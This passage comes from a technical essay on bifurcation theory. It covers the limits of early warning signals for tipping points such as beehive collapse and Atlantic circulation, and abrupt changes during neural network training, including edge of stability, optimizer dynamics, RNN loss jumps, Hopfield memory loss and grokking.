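In honey bee colonies, an early warning signal can exist in theory but be useless to a beekeeper. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) first analyzed three models of a colony. In each, rising mortality leads to collapse through a transcritical bifurcation, so the colony should recover more slowly from disturbances as collapse approaches. But in simulated one-year records, the indicators of this slowing showed no lasting, statistically significant rise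 at any sampling rate. In 10,000-day records, a significant rise took about 1,600 days to appear, far longer than a beekeeping season.

The team then used temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored each indicator by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing case above a surviving one, where guessing gives 0.5.

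| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With only five hives in each group, a useless indicator's AUC typically varies by about 0.19 from one sample to another. The table therefore cannot show that mean temperature is better than guessing, and it gives no support to variance or autocorrelation. Temperature is also a poor measure of a colony's health, since in some hives it stayed stable while the number of bees fell.

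### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

Many reported successes come from records that researchers chose because they contained a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, showed that this choice alone can create apparent warnings. They simulated systems that tipped by chance, without an approaching bifurcation. Among the runs that tipped, common indicators gave false positives at an elevated rate.

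A state has to travel from the bottom of its basin to the edge before it can leave. The pull back toward the attractor fades near the edge, so the last stretch of a record that ends in collapse is likely to contain an unusually large and persistent excursion. This raises the variance and autocorrelation even though the basin has not changed. Similar excursions died away in runs that did not tip, but a study limited to collapses leaves those runs out. It can measure how often a warning sign came before a collapse, but not how often a warning sign leads to one, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

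*Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an "excellent prediction" of the end of greenhouse Earth, when the climate cooled abruptly about 34 million years ago, but the researchers who made the prediction already knew that the shift had happened. Knowing the result can also tempt researchers to adjust their method to fit it. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, warn that a suitable choice of variable, filter and threshold can produce accurate signals of past transitions that then fail on future ones. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the method in advance, and against the bias of studying only known transitions by including records of comparable systems that did not collapse, such as the treated beehives.

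### False alarms and missed warnings

Persistent disturbances are a common source of false alarms. Let $\rho$ be the autocorrelation that the system would have if each disturbance were independent of the last, and let $\varphi$ be the autocorrelation of the disturbances themselves. The autocorrelation of the record is then

$$\frac{\rho+\varphi}{1+\rho\varphi}.$$

With a recovery rate of 1, $\rho$ is 0.37. If the weather becomes more persistent and $\varphi$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the autocorrelation of the record rises to 0.73. An observer who assumed independent disturbances would wrongly conclude that the recovery rate had fallen to 0.31. The formula is symmetric in $\rho$ and $\varphi$, so an observer cannot tell from the autocorrelation alone how much of the persistence comes from the system and how much from its surroundings. Proverbio and colleagues found strongly persistent fluctuations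 throughout the beehive record.

Real slowing can also lead to a false alarm. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a parameter that moved toward a fold and turned back just before reaching it. Their method correctly detected the loss of stability, but extrapolated it and predicted a transition that did not occur.

Warnings can also be missing, as in noise-induced tipping and some boundary crises, or come too late when one system drives another. Suppose a slow system, such as an ice sheet, affects a faster one, such as an ocean current. While the slow system tips, its influence changes much more quickly than before and can push the fast system past its own fold. Ashwin and colleagues found that warnings for the fast system then appear only while the slow one is already tipping. Decades of earlier data would not help, because the trend they contain has ended.

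### Separating the mechanisms with spectral methods

Two 2026 studies look for more specific signals than variance and autocorrelation. Both use the *Koopman operator*, a linear rule for the expected future values of measurements on a system, which applies even if the system's state follows a nonlinear rule. For equilibria, cycles and chaotic attractors alike, its eigenvalues describe how fast fluctuations fade. For noisy systems in continuous time, the corresponding decay rates are called *Ruelle–Pollicott resonances*.

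Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, use these resonances to explain a striking false alarm. Their example has two variables, with independent noise added to each:

$$\dot n = -\tfrac32 n + \tfrac1\kappa r, \qquad \dot r = \kappa n - \tfrac32 r.$$

The eigenvalues are −0.5 and −2.5 for every $\kappa$, so the system's stability never changes. But when $\kappa$ is large, a small disturbance in $n$ produces a large temporary excursion in $r$. As $\kappa$ rose slowly from 1 to 100, the variance of $r$ increased 980-fold and its autocorrelation reached 0.9997. In a comparison run where the slowest recovery rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01, the variance rose only 8.7-fold and the autocorrelation reached 0.9981. Both indicators therefore gave a stronger warning for the harmless change than for the real loss of stability.

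Fitting a linear model to both variables together gave the right answer. The estimated recovery rate stayed near 0.5 in the false alarm and fell from 0.50 to 0.05 in the comparison run. Chekroun and Lucarini also propose an index equal to the slowest recovery rate times the variance, divided by the rate at which noise adds variance. Without temporary amplification of this kind, the index cannot exceed 1. It rose from about 1.1 to 230 in the false alarm and stayed near 0.5 in the other run. These are good results, but the fit used both variables and windows that each covered about 1,000 recovery times at the start, and few natural records offer either.

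In the same theory, slow recovery is distinct from the risk of escape. Near a fold, each time the recovery rate halves, the barrier that noise has to overcome falls to an eighth of its previous height. Chekroun and Lucarini therefore estimate the recovery rate and the risk of escape separately.

*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) also covers systems that fail to keep up with a moving attractor. Its method approximates the dynamics with a few Koopman modes, includes the changing external influence as an input, and measures the error of the approximation. In a simple Atlantic model, the variance rose whether or not a run underwent rate-induced tipping, but this error rose much faster in the runs that tipped.

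Nathaniel and colleagues then analyzed ten runs of a detailed climate model, two of which ended with a much weaker circulation. Their indicator rose markedly in those two around the year 2150 and stayed comparatively small in the other eight. This is limited evidence, because only two runs tipped and an earlier study of the same runs had already linked the chosen external influence, sea ice passing through the Denmark Strait, to the weakening. They acknowledge that a rise may be hard to interpret without runs that do not tip for comparison, which someone monitoring the real Atlantic does not have.

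### What an alarm is worth

To count an alarm's errors, researchers must fix a threshold and a time horizon in advance. The *false-positive rate* is the share of systems that trigger the alarm among those that do not tip within the horizon. The *false-negative rate* is the share of tipping systems that trigger no alarm. A more sensitive threshold lowers the false-negative rate but usually raises the false-positive rate.

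Ashwin and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated system with a known fold, weak noise and a slowly changing parameter. For each combination of prediction time and horizon, they compared 100 runs that tipped with 100 that did not. Predictions were good when made close to the fold and over short horizons, but even under these favorable conditions they worsened quickly when made earlier or over longer horizons.

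Error rates can be high in practice, as they were for the beehives. Proverbio and colleagues' best indicator was falling mean temperature, and they chose the threshold that best balanced false negatives and false positives in the same ten hives. With daily data, the alarm eventually sounded in three of the five collapsing colonies and in all five survivors, a false-negative rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 100%. With readings every 20 minutes, it sounded in all ten. The alarm dates were somewhat informative, since alarms in surviving colonies tended to come closer to the usual autumn drop in temperature.

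Even an alarm with much lower error rates can be wrong most of the time if collapse is rare. Suppose an alarm misses 20% of impending collapses and goes off falsely in 20% of stable systems. If half of all monitored systems are about to tip, 80% of alarms are correct, but if only one in 20 is about to tip, the figure falls to 17%. In the second case, an alarm still raises the probability of tipping from 5% to 17%, and its absence lowers that probability to about 1%. This could justify a minor precaution, such as inspecting a hive, but not an expensive or irreversible one.

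These calculations require error rates from comparable systems. No such rates exist for the Atlantic because nobody has observed a collapse caused by human activity, which is why Lohmann calls this a "zero-shot" prediction problem. Climate models can supply estimates, but these are only as reliable as the models' treatment of the circulation. A rise in the Atlantic indicators is a reason to keep measuring and to look for a physical cause, but it can't be converted into a probability of collapse without a tested error rate.

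## Gradient descent with large learning rates

A neural network in training is easier to study than the Atlantic, because engineers know the rule of change exactly and can run it as often as they like. The simplest rule is *gradient descent*. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the training loss, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The parameter is the learning rate $\eta$, which scales the steps.

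### Where a minimum loses stability

Suppose first that the model has one weight and the loss is exactly quadratic, with curvature $\lambda$. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. The weight converges if $\eta\lambda$ is below 2. If it is above 2, the weight overshoots the minimum by more at every step.

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The largest curvature, called the *sharpness*, therefore determines whether gradient descent converges. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the multipliers are $-0.8$ and 0.91, so the distance to the minimum shrinks in both directions.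 At 0.11, they are $-1.2$ and 0.89, so the weights diverge in the first direction and converge in the second.

On a quadratic, nothing stops the growth. On any other loss the higher-order terms take over, and the crossing at $\eta\lambda = 2$ is a flip bifurcation, in which an alternation between two states appears or disappears. As at a Hopf bifurcation, the loss of stability can be soft or hard. For a single weight, Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, uses the sign of

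$$3\,(L''')^2 - L''\,L''''$$

at the minimum. If it is positive, a stable alternation starts next to the minimum just past the threshold. If it is negative, an unstable alternation exists before the threshold and marks the edge of a shrinking basin. The loss $x^2/2 + x^4/4$ is an example of the second case. Its minimum is stable up to $\eta = 2$, but at $\eta = 1.9$ every run that starts more than 0.23 away diverges, and at $\eta = 1.99$ a distance of 0.07 is already too much.

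### The double well

The loss $(u^2-1)^2/4$ has the same shape as the untilted valley of the first section. Both minima have curvature 2, so they lose stability at $\eta = 1$. The test gives $3\cdot 36 - 2\cdot 6 = 96$, which means a soft loss. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out what follows. Just above $\eta = 1$, the weight alternates between

$$u_\pm = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{1+\tfrac3\eta} \pm \sqrt{1-\tfrac1\eta}\right).$$

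Here, gradient descent keeps overshooting the minimum and ends up alternating between two points. They are only 0.10 apart at $\eta = 1.01$, but at $\eta = 1.2$ they are at 0.73 and 1.14.

| Learning rate | What changes above it |
|---|---|
| 0.828 | The loss can rise at individual steps, although runs still converge |
| 1 | Each minimum gives way to an alternation between two points |
| 1.236 | The two-point cycle gives way to a four-point cycle |
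| 1.302 | The period has doubled infinitely often, and chaos begins |
| 1.598 | The weight can hop between the wells |
| 2 | Nearly all runs diverge |

Hopping begins through a collision much like the boundary crisis of the logistic map, which merges the two chaotic attractors into one. A weight larger than $\sqrt{1+1/\eta}$ lands on the other side of zero at the next step, and the chaotic motion in each well first reaches that far at $\eta = 1.598$. At $\eta = 1.6$, only an interval of weights about 0.03 wide leads across zero, so hops are rare.

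This loss also describes the two-weight network from the section on symmetric systems, without weight decay and with both weights equal to $u$. The network multiplies its input by $u^2$, so a hop between wells, which flips the sign of both weights, doesn't change the output. At $\eta = 1$ the output stops settling. At $\eta = 1.2$ the network multiplies its input by 0.53 and 1.30 in alternate steps, when it should multiply by 1. Lowering the learning rate below 1 brings the network back to a minimum, with no hysteresis.

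Hofmann finds nearly the same sequence in longer chains of equal weights. In the limit of infinite depth, the two-point cycle lasts until the learning rate reaches 1.252 times the value at which the minimum loses stability, the period doublings accumulate at 1.327 times that value, and gradient descent no longer diverges.

### Chaos and fractal boundaries

Gradient descent can be chaotic even without random data or noise. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied losses with a smooth large-scale shape and many tiny dips. If the steps are too large to resolve the dips, the weights can wander chaotically and settle into a statistical distribution concentrated near the large-scale minima. They sometimes escape these minima too.

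When the two weights $a$ and $b$ can differ, the loss is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, and every point on the curve $ab = 1$ is a minimum with sharpness $a^2+b^2$. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the exact learning rate below which almost every start converges. With $s = a^2+b^2$ at the starting point, it is

$$\eta^* = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{8}{s+\sqrt{s^2-16(ab-1)}}\right\}.$$

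The minimum at $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$ has a sharpness of 4.25 and loses stability at $\eta = 0.47$. For weights that start very close to it, $\eta^*$ is about 0.94. At learning rates between these two values, the weights leave this minimum and nearly always converge to a flatter one.

At the border of the region from which gradient descent converges, the minimum it reaches becomes unpredictable. Liang and Montúfar prove that starting points in an arbitrarily small neighborhood of the border can lead to minima of every possible sharpness below $2/\eta$. They also prove that the number of distinguishable trajectories at least triples with each step, a standard sign of chaos. Adding weight decay turns the border from smooth to fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249 in a reduced two-dimensional picture. They observed similar sensitivity in deep networks trained on real data, though their proofs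 cover only matrix factorization.

However, all the minima in the two-weight example compute the same function, so an experimenter who could not predict the final weights could still predict the trained network's output for a given input.

### The edge of stability

In real training the learning rate is often fixed while the curvature changes, unlike in the double well, where the curvature at the minimum is fixed and the learning rate is raised. Cohen and colleagues documented this in 2021 by training networks with gradient descent, using the whole dataset at every step. The sharpness kept rising while it was below $2/\eta$, which they called *progressive sharpening*. In one image classifier trained with very small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228.

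With ordinary steps the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$ much sooner. In a small network with $\eta = 0.01$, it climbed to 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillation was at first too small to noticeably affect the loss, which fell smoothly for about 215 more steps and then spiked. Training did not diverge, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 while the loss rose and fell over short stretches but kept falling over long ones. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*. In another run they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately started rising toward its new limit of 300.

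The delay before the spike resembles the delayed loss of stability at a slowly crossed bifurcation. In *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, Itin (2026) applied the theory of this delay to gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients. With a common momentum setting, if the sharpness rises very slowly from half its threshold, the weights should leave the minimum only when the sharpness reaches about 1.08 times the threshold. When Itin controlled how a network crossed the threshold, the measured oscillation followed the theory without any fitted parameters, and noise shortened the delay.

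Networks usually train on small random batches of data. In that setting, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness does not level off at any fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Itin cites later work in which a sharpness computed on the batches is at the threshold while the sharpness on the full dataset stays below it.

### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the hovering with the cubic term of the loss. Let $x$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Their simplified equations are

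$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{\beta}{2}x_t^2\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the speed of progressive sharpening and $\beta$ measures how steeply the sharpness varies with the weights. While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once $y$ is positive, $x$ flips sign at every step and grows. When $|x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the cubic term pushes the weights toward flatter regions faster than training sharpens them. The sharpness then drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle starts again.

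In the remaining directions training proceeds almost normally, so the loss can keep falling. Damian and colleagues show that the weights stay close to a path that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. But the smoothed form of their two equations conserves a quantity, as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy, so the size of each cycle depends on its starting point. The simplified model therefore explains why the oscillation stays bounded, but it has no attractor for the oscillation to settle into.

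Gan connects the edge of stability to bifurcation theory more directly. Large networks have a continuous set of minima, because many combinations of weights fit the data equally well. Moving along this set changes nothing to first order, so the map has multipliers of $+1$ there, and the standard flip theorem does not apply. Gan separates motion perpendicular to the set from motion tangent to it. In the perpendicular directions, the weights undergo a flip bifurcation, and a first Lyapunov coefficient determines whether a stable alternation exists. (Gan's sign convention is the reverse of the one used earlier for Hopf bifurcations, so a positive coefficient here means a soft loss of stability.) In the tangent directions, an oscillation of amplitude $p$ makes the weights drift toward lower sharpness, by an amount proportional to $\eta p^2$ every two steps.

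The drift can then end the oscillation that causes it. Gan considers a minimum where the coefficient is positive and the sharpness varies along the set of minima, and proves that gradient descent with $\eta$ equal to 2 divided by the sharpness at that minimum converges to the set from every nearby start. Classical theory guarantees convergence only for smaller learning rates.

The alternation therefore plays a different role here than in the double well. As *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) makes explicit, the alternation is a stage on the way to a flatter minimum when the weights can drift to one, but it is the attractor when every minimum is too sharp for the learning rate, as in the double well above $\eta = 1$.

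Gan's theorem is local and does not explain why real networks should have positive coefficients, although early measurements on simple networks suggest that they do. It also assumes that one direction is sharper than all others. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer at the edge and found several curvatures simultaneously between 5% and 14% above $2/\eta$. Neither Gan's theorem nor the two-variable equations of Damian and colleagues cover that case.

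### Why the curvature ends up at the threshold

These accounts start from weights that are already near the edge. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, looks for a reason why training should reach it from any starting point. Let $d_k$ be the change in the weights at step $k$, and let $r_k$ be the curvature along that step, suitably averaged. The change in the loss is then exactly

$$L_{k+1} - L_k = -\frac{|d_k|^2}{2}\left(\frac2\eta - r_k\right).$$

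Adding this up over $K$ steps gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}|d_k|^2\left(\frac2\eta - r_k\right) = 2\,(L_0 - L_K).$$

The right-hand side is limited because the loss can fall only so far. If the weights keep moving enough that the sum of squared steps grows without bound while the loss stays bounded, the average curvature along the steps, weighted by $|d_k|^2$, must approach $2/\eta$. Litman confirmed this in training runs at four learning rates.

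The condition that the weights keep moving is essential. On a quadratic with a small learning rate, the steps shrink so fast that their squares have a finite sum. The identity still holds, but the curvature stays below $2/\eta$. Litman's result thus explains why persistent motion must take place at the threshold, but not why progressive sharpening occurs, which Gan also lists as unsolved.

The curvature along the step can also differ from the sharpness. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained one small network with 13 optimizers and compared its sharpness with the predicted threshold. For plain gradient descent, the typical ratio of sharpness to threshold rose from 0.90 at the lowest of five learning rates to 1.62 at the highest. For AdaGrad, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately, the ratio reached 21. Replacing the sharpness with the curvature along the update removed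 most of these differences, and Farid's transformer showed the same pattern. For gradient descent, though, a curvature of exactly $2/\eta$ along the step is equivalent to the step leaving the loss unchanged, so a value near $2/\eta$ is partly a restatement that large movements make little net progress.

### Adaptive optimizers

Engineers usually train large networks with Adam, which combines momentum with a separate scale for each weight, based on the recent size of its gradients. The relevant curvature is then the *preconditioned* sharpness, computed after this rescaling, and its threshold is

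$$\frac2\eta\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

where $\beta_1$ is the momentum setting. At the usual value of 0.9 this is $38/\eta$. The unscaled sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned one hovers, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out.

Adam has its own feedback loop, which Fong and Yang (2026) describe in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*. If the curvature along the step is too high, the weights overshoot and the gradients grow. Adam then takes smaller steps, which lowers the rescaled curvature. If the curvature is too low, the gradients shrink and the steps lengthen. This happens even on a quadratic, where plain gradient descent either converges or diverges. The theory predicts that successive gradients should point in nearly opposite directions, and Fong and Yang observed such reversals in networks as large as GPT-2 medium, a language model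 with a few hundred million weights. Averaging the weights over time smoothed the loss curve and often lowered the loss.

Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold*, studied RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam without momentum. On a quadratic, RMSProp's minimum is unstable above a learning rate of $2\epsilon/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the common choice $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and a sharpness of 1, this threshold is $2\times10^{-8}$, far below any learning rate used in practice. Although the minimum is unstable, they prove that every run ends up in a bounded region around it, where they found two-point cycles, closed loops and chaos. The region's size is at most proportional to the learning rate, so an engineer can bring the weights closer to the minimum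 by lowering the learning rate.

### What large steps change

A large learning rate limits which minima training can end in, because a minimum sharper than $2/\eta$ repels nearly all nearby weights. Hofmann's analysis of the two-weight network shows how the selection works. With very small steps, the difference $\Delta = a^2 - b^2$ never changes. With larger ones,

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \left(1 - \eta^2 (ab-1)^2\right)\Delta_t,$$

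so moderate oscillations in the error $ab-1$ even out the two weights and lower the sharpness. At $\eta = 0.9$ the stability limit is 2.22. By Hofmann's approximate formula, a run that starts beside a minimum of sharpness 2.40 ends near one of about 2.15. The oscillation carries it past the limit but stops short of the flattest minimum, at 2. This orderly preference for flatter minima does not extend to the border of convergence, where Liang and Montúfar found no simple bias.

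In this example the selection affects only the weights, since $ab$ is 1 before and after. Larger networks at different minima can fit the training data equally well but follow different rules on new data, as the networks trained on parentheses did, so the learning rate could influence which rule a network learns. But sharpness alone does not identify the rule, and Cohen and colleagues say they do not know whether sharp solutions differ in any important way from others. Testing for such an influence would require training at several learning rates and comparing the networks' behavior on inputs where the candidate rules disagree.

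Even when a minimum's loss of stability changes a network's output, it may change only part of it. Hofmann finds that in linear networks with many inputs and outputs, each independent pattern in the data has its own learning-rate threshold, and the strongest pattern loses stability first. Just above the first threshold, the network's response to that pattern oscillates, while its responses to weaker patterns can still converge. The best learning rate can lie in this range.

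Engineers who see the sharpness cross $2/\eta$ therefore learn about the optimizer. Itin also attributes these bifurcations to the optimizer's map and distinguishes them from bifurcations in the trained model's own activity. If the attractor of the learning process changes from one set of weights to an alternation around it, the network may compute nearly the same function throughout, and the results it reliably produces when it runs can stay the same.

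## Abrupt changes while neural networks train

A bifurcation in the optimizer's dynamics can leave a network's output almost unchanged. The network's behavior also sometimes jumps while its weights change smoothly.

### Smooth training, abrupt behavior

A *recurrent network* feeds its activity back into itself at every step. The smallest has one neuron, with activity $h$:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + b).$$

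Suppose every run starts at $h = 1$. The activity settles at 0.74 if the weight $b$ is −0.53, but at −0.99 if $b$ is −0.54. The upper equilibrium disappears at $b \approx -0.533$, where it meets an unstable one in a fold. A short test could miss the change, because at $b = -0.54$ the activity lingers near the lost equilibrium's former position, called its ghost, and is still near 0.7 after 20 steps.

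Suppose gradient descent adjusts $b$ to bring the final activity to zero, with the square of that activity as the loss. As $b$ falls from zero to the fold, the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.5. The next small step raises it to 0.97. No value of $b$ can bring the activity to zero, because any equilibrium of this neuron between −0.71 and 0.71 is unstable.

This jump is a bifurcation of the *learned dynamics*, the network's behavior with its weights fixed. The *learning process*, which changes the weights, did not bifurcate, because its own parameter, the learning rate, stayed constant.

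Farid divides a language model's activity more finely, into three "clocks". One counts the layers that each token's representation passes through, another the training steps, and the third the tokens the model generates. The weights stay fixed during generation, and each training step changes them only in proportion to the learning rate, so they can be treated as constant on the layer and token clocks. Farid names two exceptions. During in-context learning, layers can imitate steps of gradient descent on examples in the prompt, so the model appears to learn with fixed weights. When developers train a model on text that it generated, the learned dynamics influence the learning process.

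The concept of an attractor applies only approximately to language models, because a forward pass ends after 6 to about 100 layers and a growing text never returns to an earlier state. Recurrent networks can run indefinitely, so they provide cleaner evidence of bifurcations.

### Loss jumps in recurrent networks

According to Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Doya was the first to point out that even a one-neuron network can pass through a fold during training and may then be unable to reach its target. Later studies differed on how much this matters. One found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, while another observed large gradients at bifurcation boundaries.

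Eisenmann and colleagues proved a link between bifurcations and the gradient of the loss in recurrent networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In the simplest case, positive activity follows $z_{t+1} = az_t + 1$ and settles at $1/(1-a)$. This equilibrium is 10 at $a = 0.9$, where it moves at a rate of 100 per unit of $a$, and 100 at $a = 0.99$, where the rate is 10,000. As $a$ approaches 1, the equilibrium goes to infinity. They proved that when a stable equilibrium or cycle disappears in this way, the gradient tends to infinity for every starting state in its basin, whatever the size of the network. A single training step can then change the weights by a large amount. According to their analysis, other bifurcations make the gradient vanish, which stalls training.

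They also developed an algorithm that finds the equilibria and cycles of such networks exactly. They used it to show that cliffs in the loss closely follow bifurcation curves, and that the loss jumps when training crosses one of these curves. A method called generalized teacher forcing, which keeps pulling the network's activity toward the real data during training, completely eliminates certain types of bifurcation.

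### Memories formed and lost

In a *Hopfield network*, each memory is an attractor. The network starts from a distorted version of a stored pattern and settles into the original, so a memory fits the definition of an effective goal. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) followed the attractors of an 81-neuron network while it learned six random patterns. The network used a Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

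When activity and weights both count as state, the whole learning system has fixed parameters and therefore no bifurcations. To find bifurcations of the learned dynamics, the paper freezes the weights at their values at training time $t$, removes the input and uses $t$ as the parameter.

At first the frozen network had a single attractor, at zero. At $t = 6.5$ that equilibrium lost its stability in a pitchfork bifurcation, which produced two mirror-image attractors. A pair of saddle-node bifurcations at $t \approx 22.9$ added two more attractors, and two further pairs near $t = 35.9$ added four. New attractors did not always correspond to separate memories. At $t = 200$, one attractor stored the third pattern and the other stored a blend of the remaining five. By $t = 500$ the fifth pattern had its own attractor, but by $t = 2000$ that attractor had vanished and the pattern was part of a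 blend again.

The network was still training on the fifth pattern when it lost that memory. Essex and colleagues conclude that the same bifurcations cause both this kind of loss and *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network abruptly loses an old task while learning a new one. The outcome also depended heavily on the data. A second set of six random patterns, with the same statistics as the first, produced six separate memories.

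Engineers rarely train modern networks with Hebbian learning, and a Hopfield network with symmetric connections can settle only into equilibria, not cycles or chaos. But the experiment directly shows an effective goal disappearing during training, because the researchers tracked the attractors themselves rather than inferring a bifurcation from a jump in the loss.

### Why one task can improve while another worsens

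Gradient descent changes the weights according to how the network's activity depends on them. This dependence can become extreme near a bifurcation. Close to zero, the normal form of a pitchfork in a step-by-step system is $h_{t+1} = (1+\mu)h_t$, with the bifurcation at $\mu = 0$. After $t$ steps the activity is $(1+\mu)^t h_0$, and its sensitivity to the parameter is

$$\frac{dh_t}{d\mu} = t(1+\mu)^{t-1}h_0.$$

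At $\mu = 0$, the sensitivity at step $t$ is $t h_0$. The total sensitivity over $T$ steps, taken as the square root of the sum of squares, is about $h_0T^{3/2}/\sqrt3$, so a run four times as long is about eight times as sensitive. At $\mu = -0.5$, the total never exceeds $1.8h_0$, however long the run.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, derive the $T^{3/2}$ growth for bifurcations in which an eigenvalue reaches $+1$. This growth is an upper limit; in the pitchfork, for example, the cubic term slows it once the activity is no longer very small. Their theory covers five normal forms: the pitchfork, the transcritical, the saddle-node, the flip and the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, which is the step-by-step counterpart of the Hopf. In the first four, a single pattern of activity comes to dominate the network's response to changes in its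 weights. Two patterns dominate in the Neimark–Sacker case because the critical eigenvalues form a complex pair.

When one pattern dominates, every subtask has to learn through it. Let $a_m$ measure how much subtask $m$'s loss would rise if the pattern became stronger, and let $a$ be the sum of these numbers over all subtasks. The loss of subtask $m$ then changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dL_m}{ds} \approx -c\,a_m a,$$

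where $s$ is training time and $c$ is positive. Suppose that $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = -1$, so that $a = 2$. The first loss falls at a rate of $6c$ while the second rises at $2c$. The total falls at $4c$, so a developer who watched only the total would see improvement.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested this with a recurrent network that had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and follow a repeating orbit from others. Near training step 8,800, the fixed-point loss dropped abruptly and the orbit loss rose. The orbit loss stayed high for much longer, but the network eventually learned both subtasks. Near isolated bifurcations, the formula generally predicted which losses would rise and which would fall, but it failed where more than one pattern mattered.

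In the same task, adjusting the training steps along one of the most sensitive directions did not remove the large swings in the loss, but adjusting them along three did. This suggests that developers could reduce this interference without avoiding the bifurcation.

The theory predicts how learning behaves near a bifurcation, but seeing that behavior does not by itself show that a bifurcation is near. Hazelden and Shea-Brown caution that high sensitivity concentrated in one pattern can have other causes, such as a change in a region where the activity merely moves slowly.

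### Plateaus that end suddenly

A loss that stays flat for a long time and then drops can look like a bifurcation even if the learning process has the same attractors throughout. The two-weight network from the section on symmetric systems is an example. Without weight decay, and with both weights equal to $w$, its loss is $\tfrac12(1-w^2)^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps follows

$$\dot w = w - w^3.$$

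The origin is a saddle point, where the loss is 0.5. A small $w$ grows as $e^t$, but the loss barely changes while $w^2$ is tiny.

| Starting weight | Time until the loss falls to 0.45 | Further time until it falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.00001 | 10.1 | 1.8 |

A smaller starting weight makes the plateau longer without making the drop slower. The plateau shows no sign of critical slowing down, because $w$ grows at a constant exponential rate until it is large. Someone measuring $w$ would see it grow steadily while the loss stayed flat.

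Saddle points also matter when a parameter changes. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, gradually increased the strength of weight decay in a network that classified handwritten digits, and trained it to convergence at each strength. The error jumped at five main points, where the network lost its ability to recognize particular digits. In three networks with different weights, the error jumped at the same strengths. The researchers trace each jump to a saddle point that separates two minima of the regularized loss. Here the attractor of the learning process shifts as weight decay changes, whereas in the two-weight example it stays in place and the weights take time to reach it.

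### Grokking near an exchange of stability

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new data until, much later, it suddenly generalizes. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, reproduced this in a classifier simple enough to solve. Its $N$ training points all have the same label, and each point $x$ has $d$ coordinates of random noise. The classifier computes $S\cdot x + b$, where $S$ is a list of $d$ weights and $b$ is a bias, and is correct when the result is negative.

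The general solution is to ignore the noise and make $b$ very negative. An overfitted classifier also uses $S$, which happens to give the right answer on the training points but not on new ones. If $s$ is the typical size of $S\cdot x$, accuracy on new points is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{|b|}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is 58% when $|b|$ is a fifth of $s$, and 98% when it is twice $s$.

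Beck and colleagues proved that the long-term result depends on whether some plane through the origin has all the training points on one side. For large datasets, such a plane almost certainly exists if $d/N$ is above 1/2, and $S$ then grows forever along with $b$. Below 1/2 there is almost certainly no such plane, so $S$ levels off while $|b|$ keeps growing, and accuracy approaches 100%. The two solutions exchange stability at $d/N = 1/2$.

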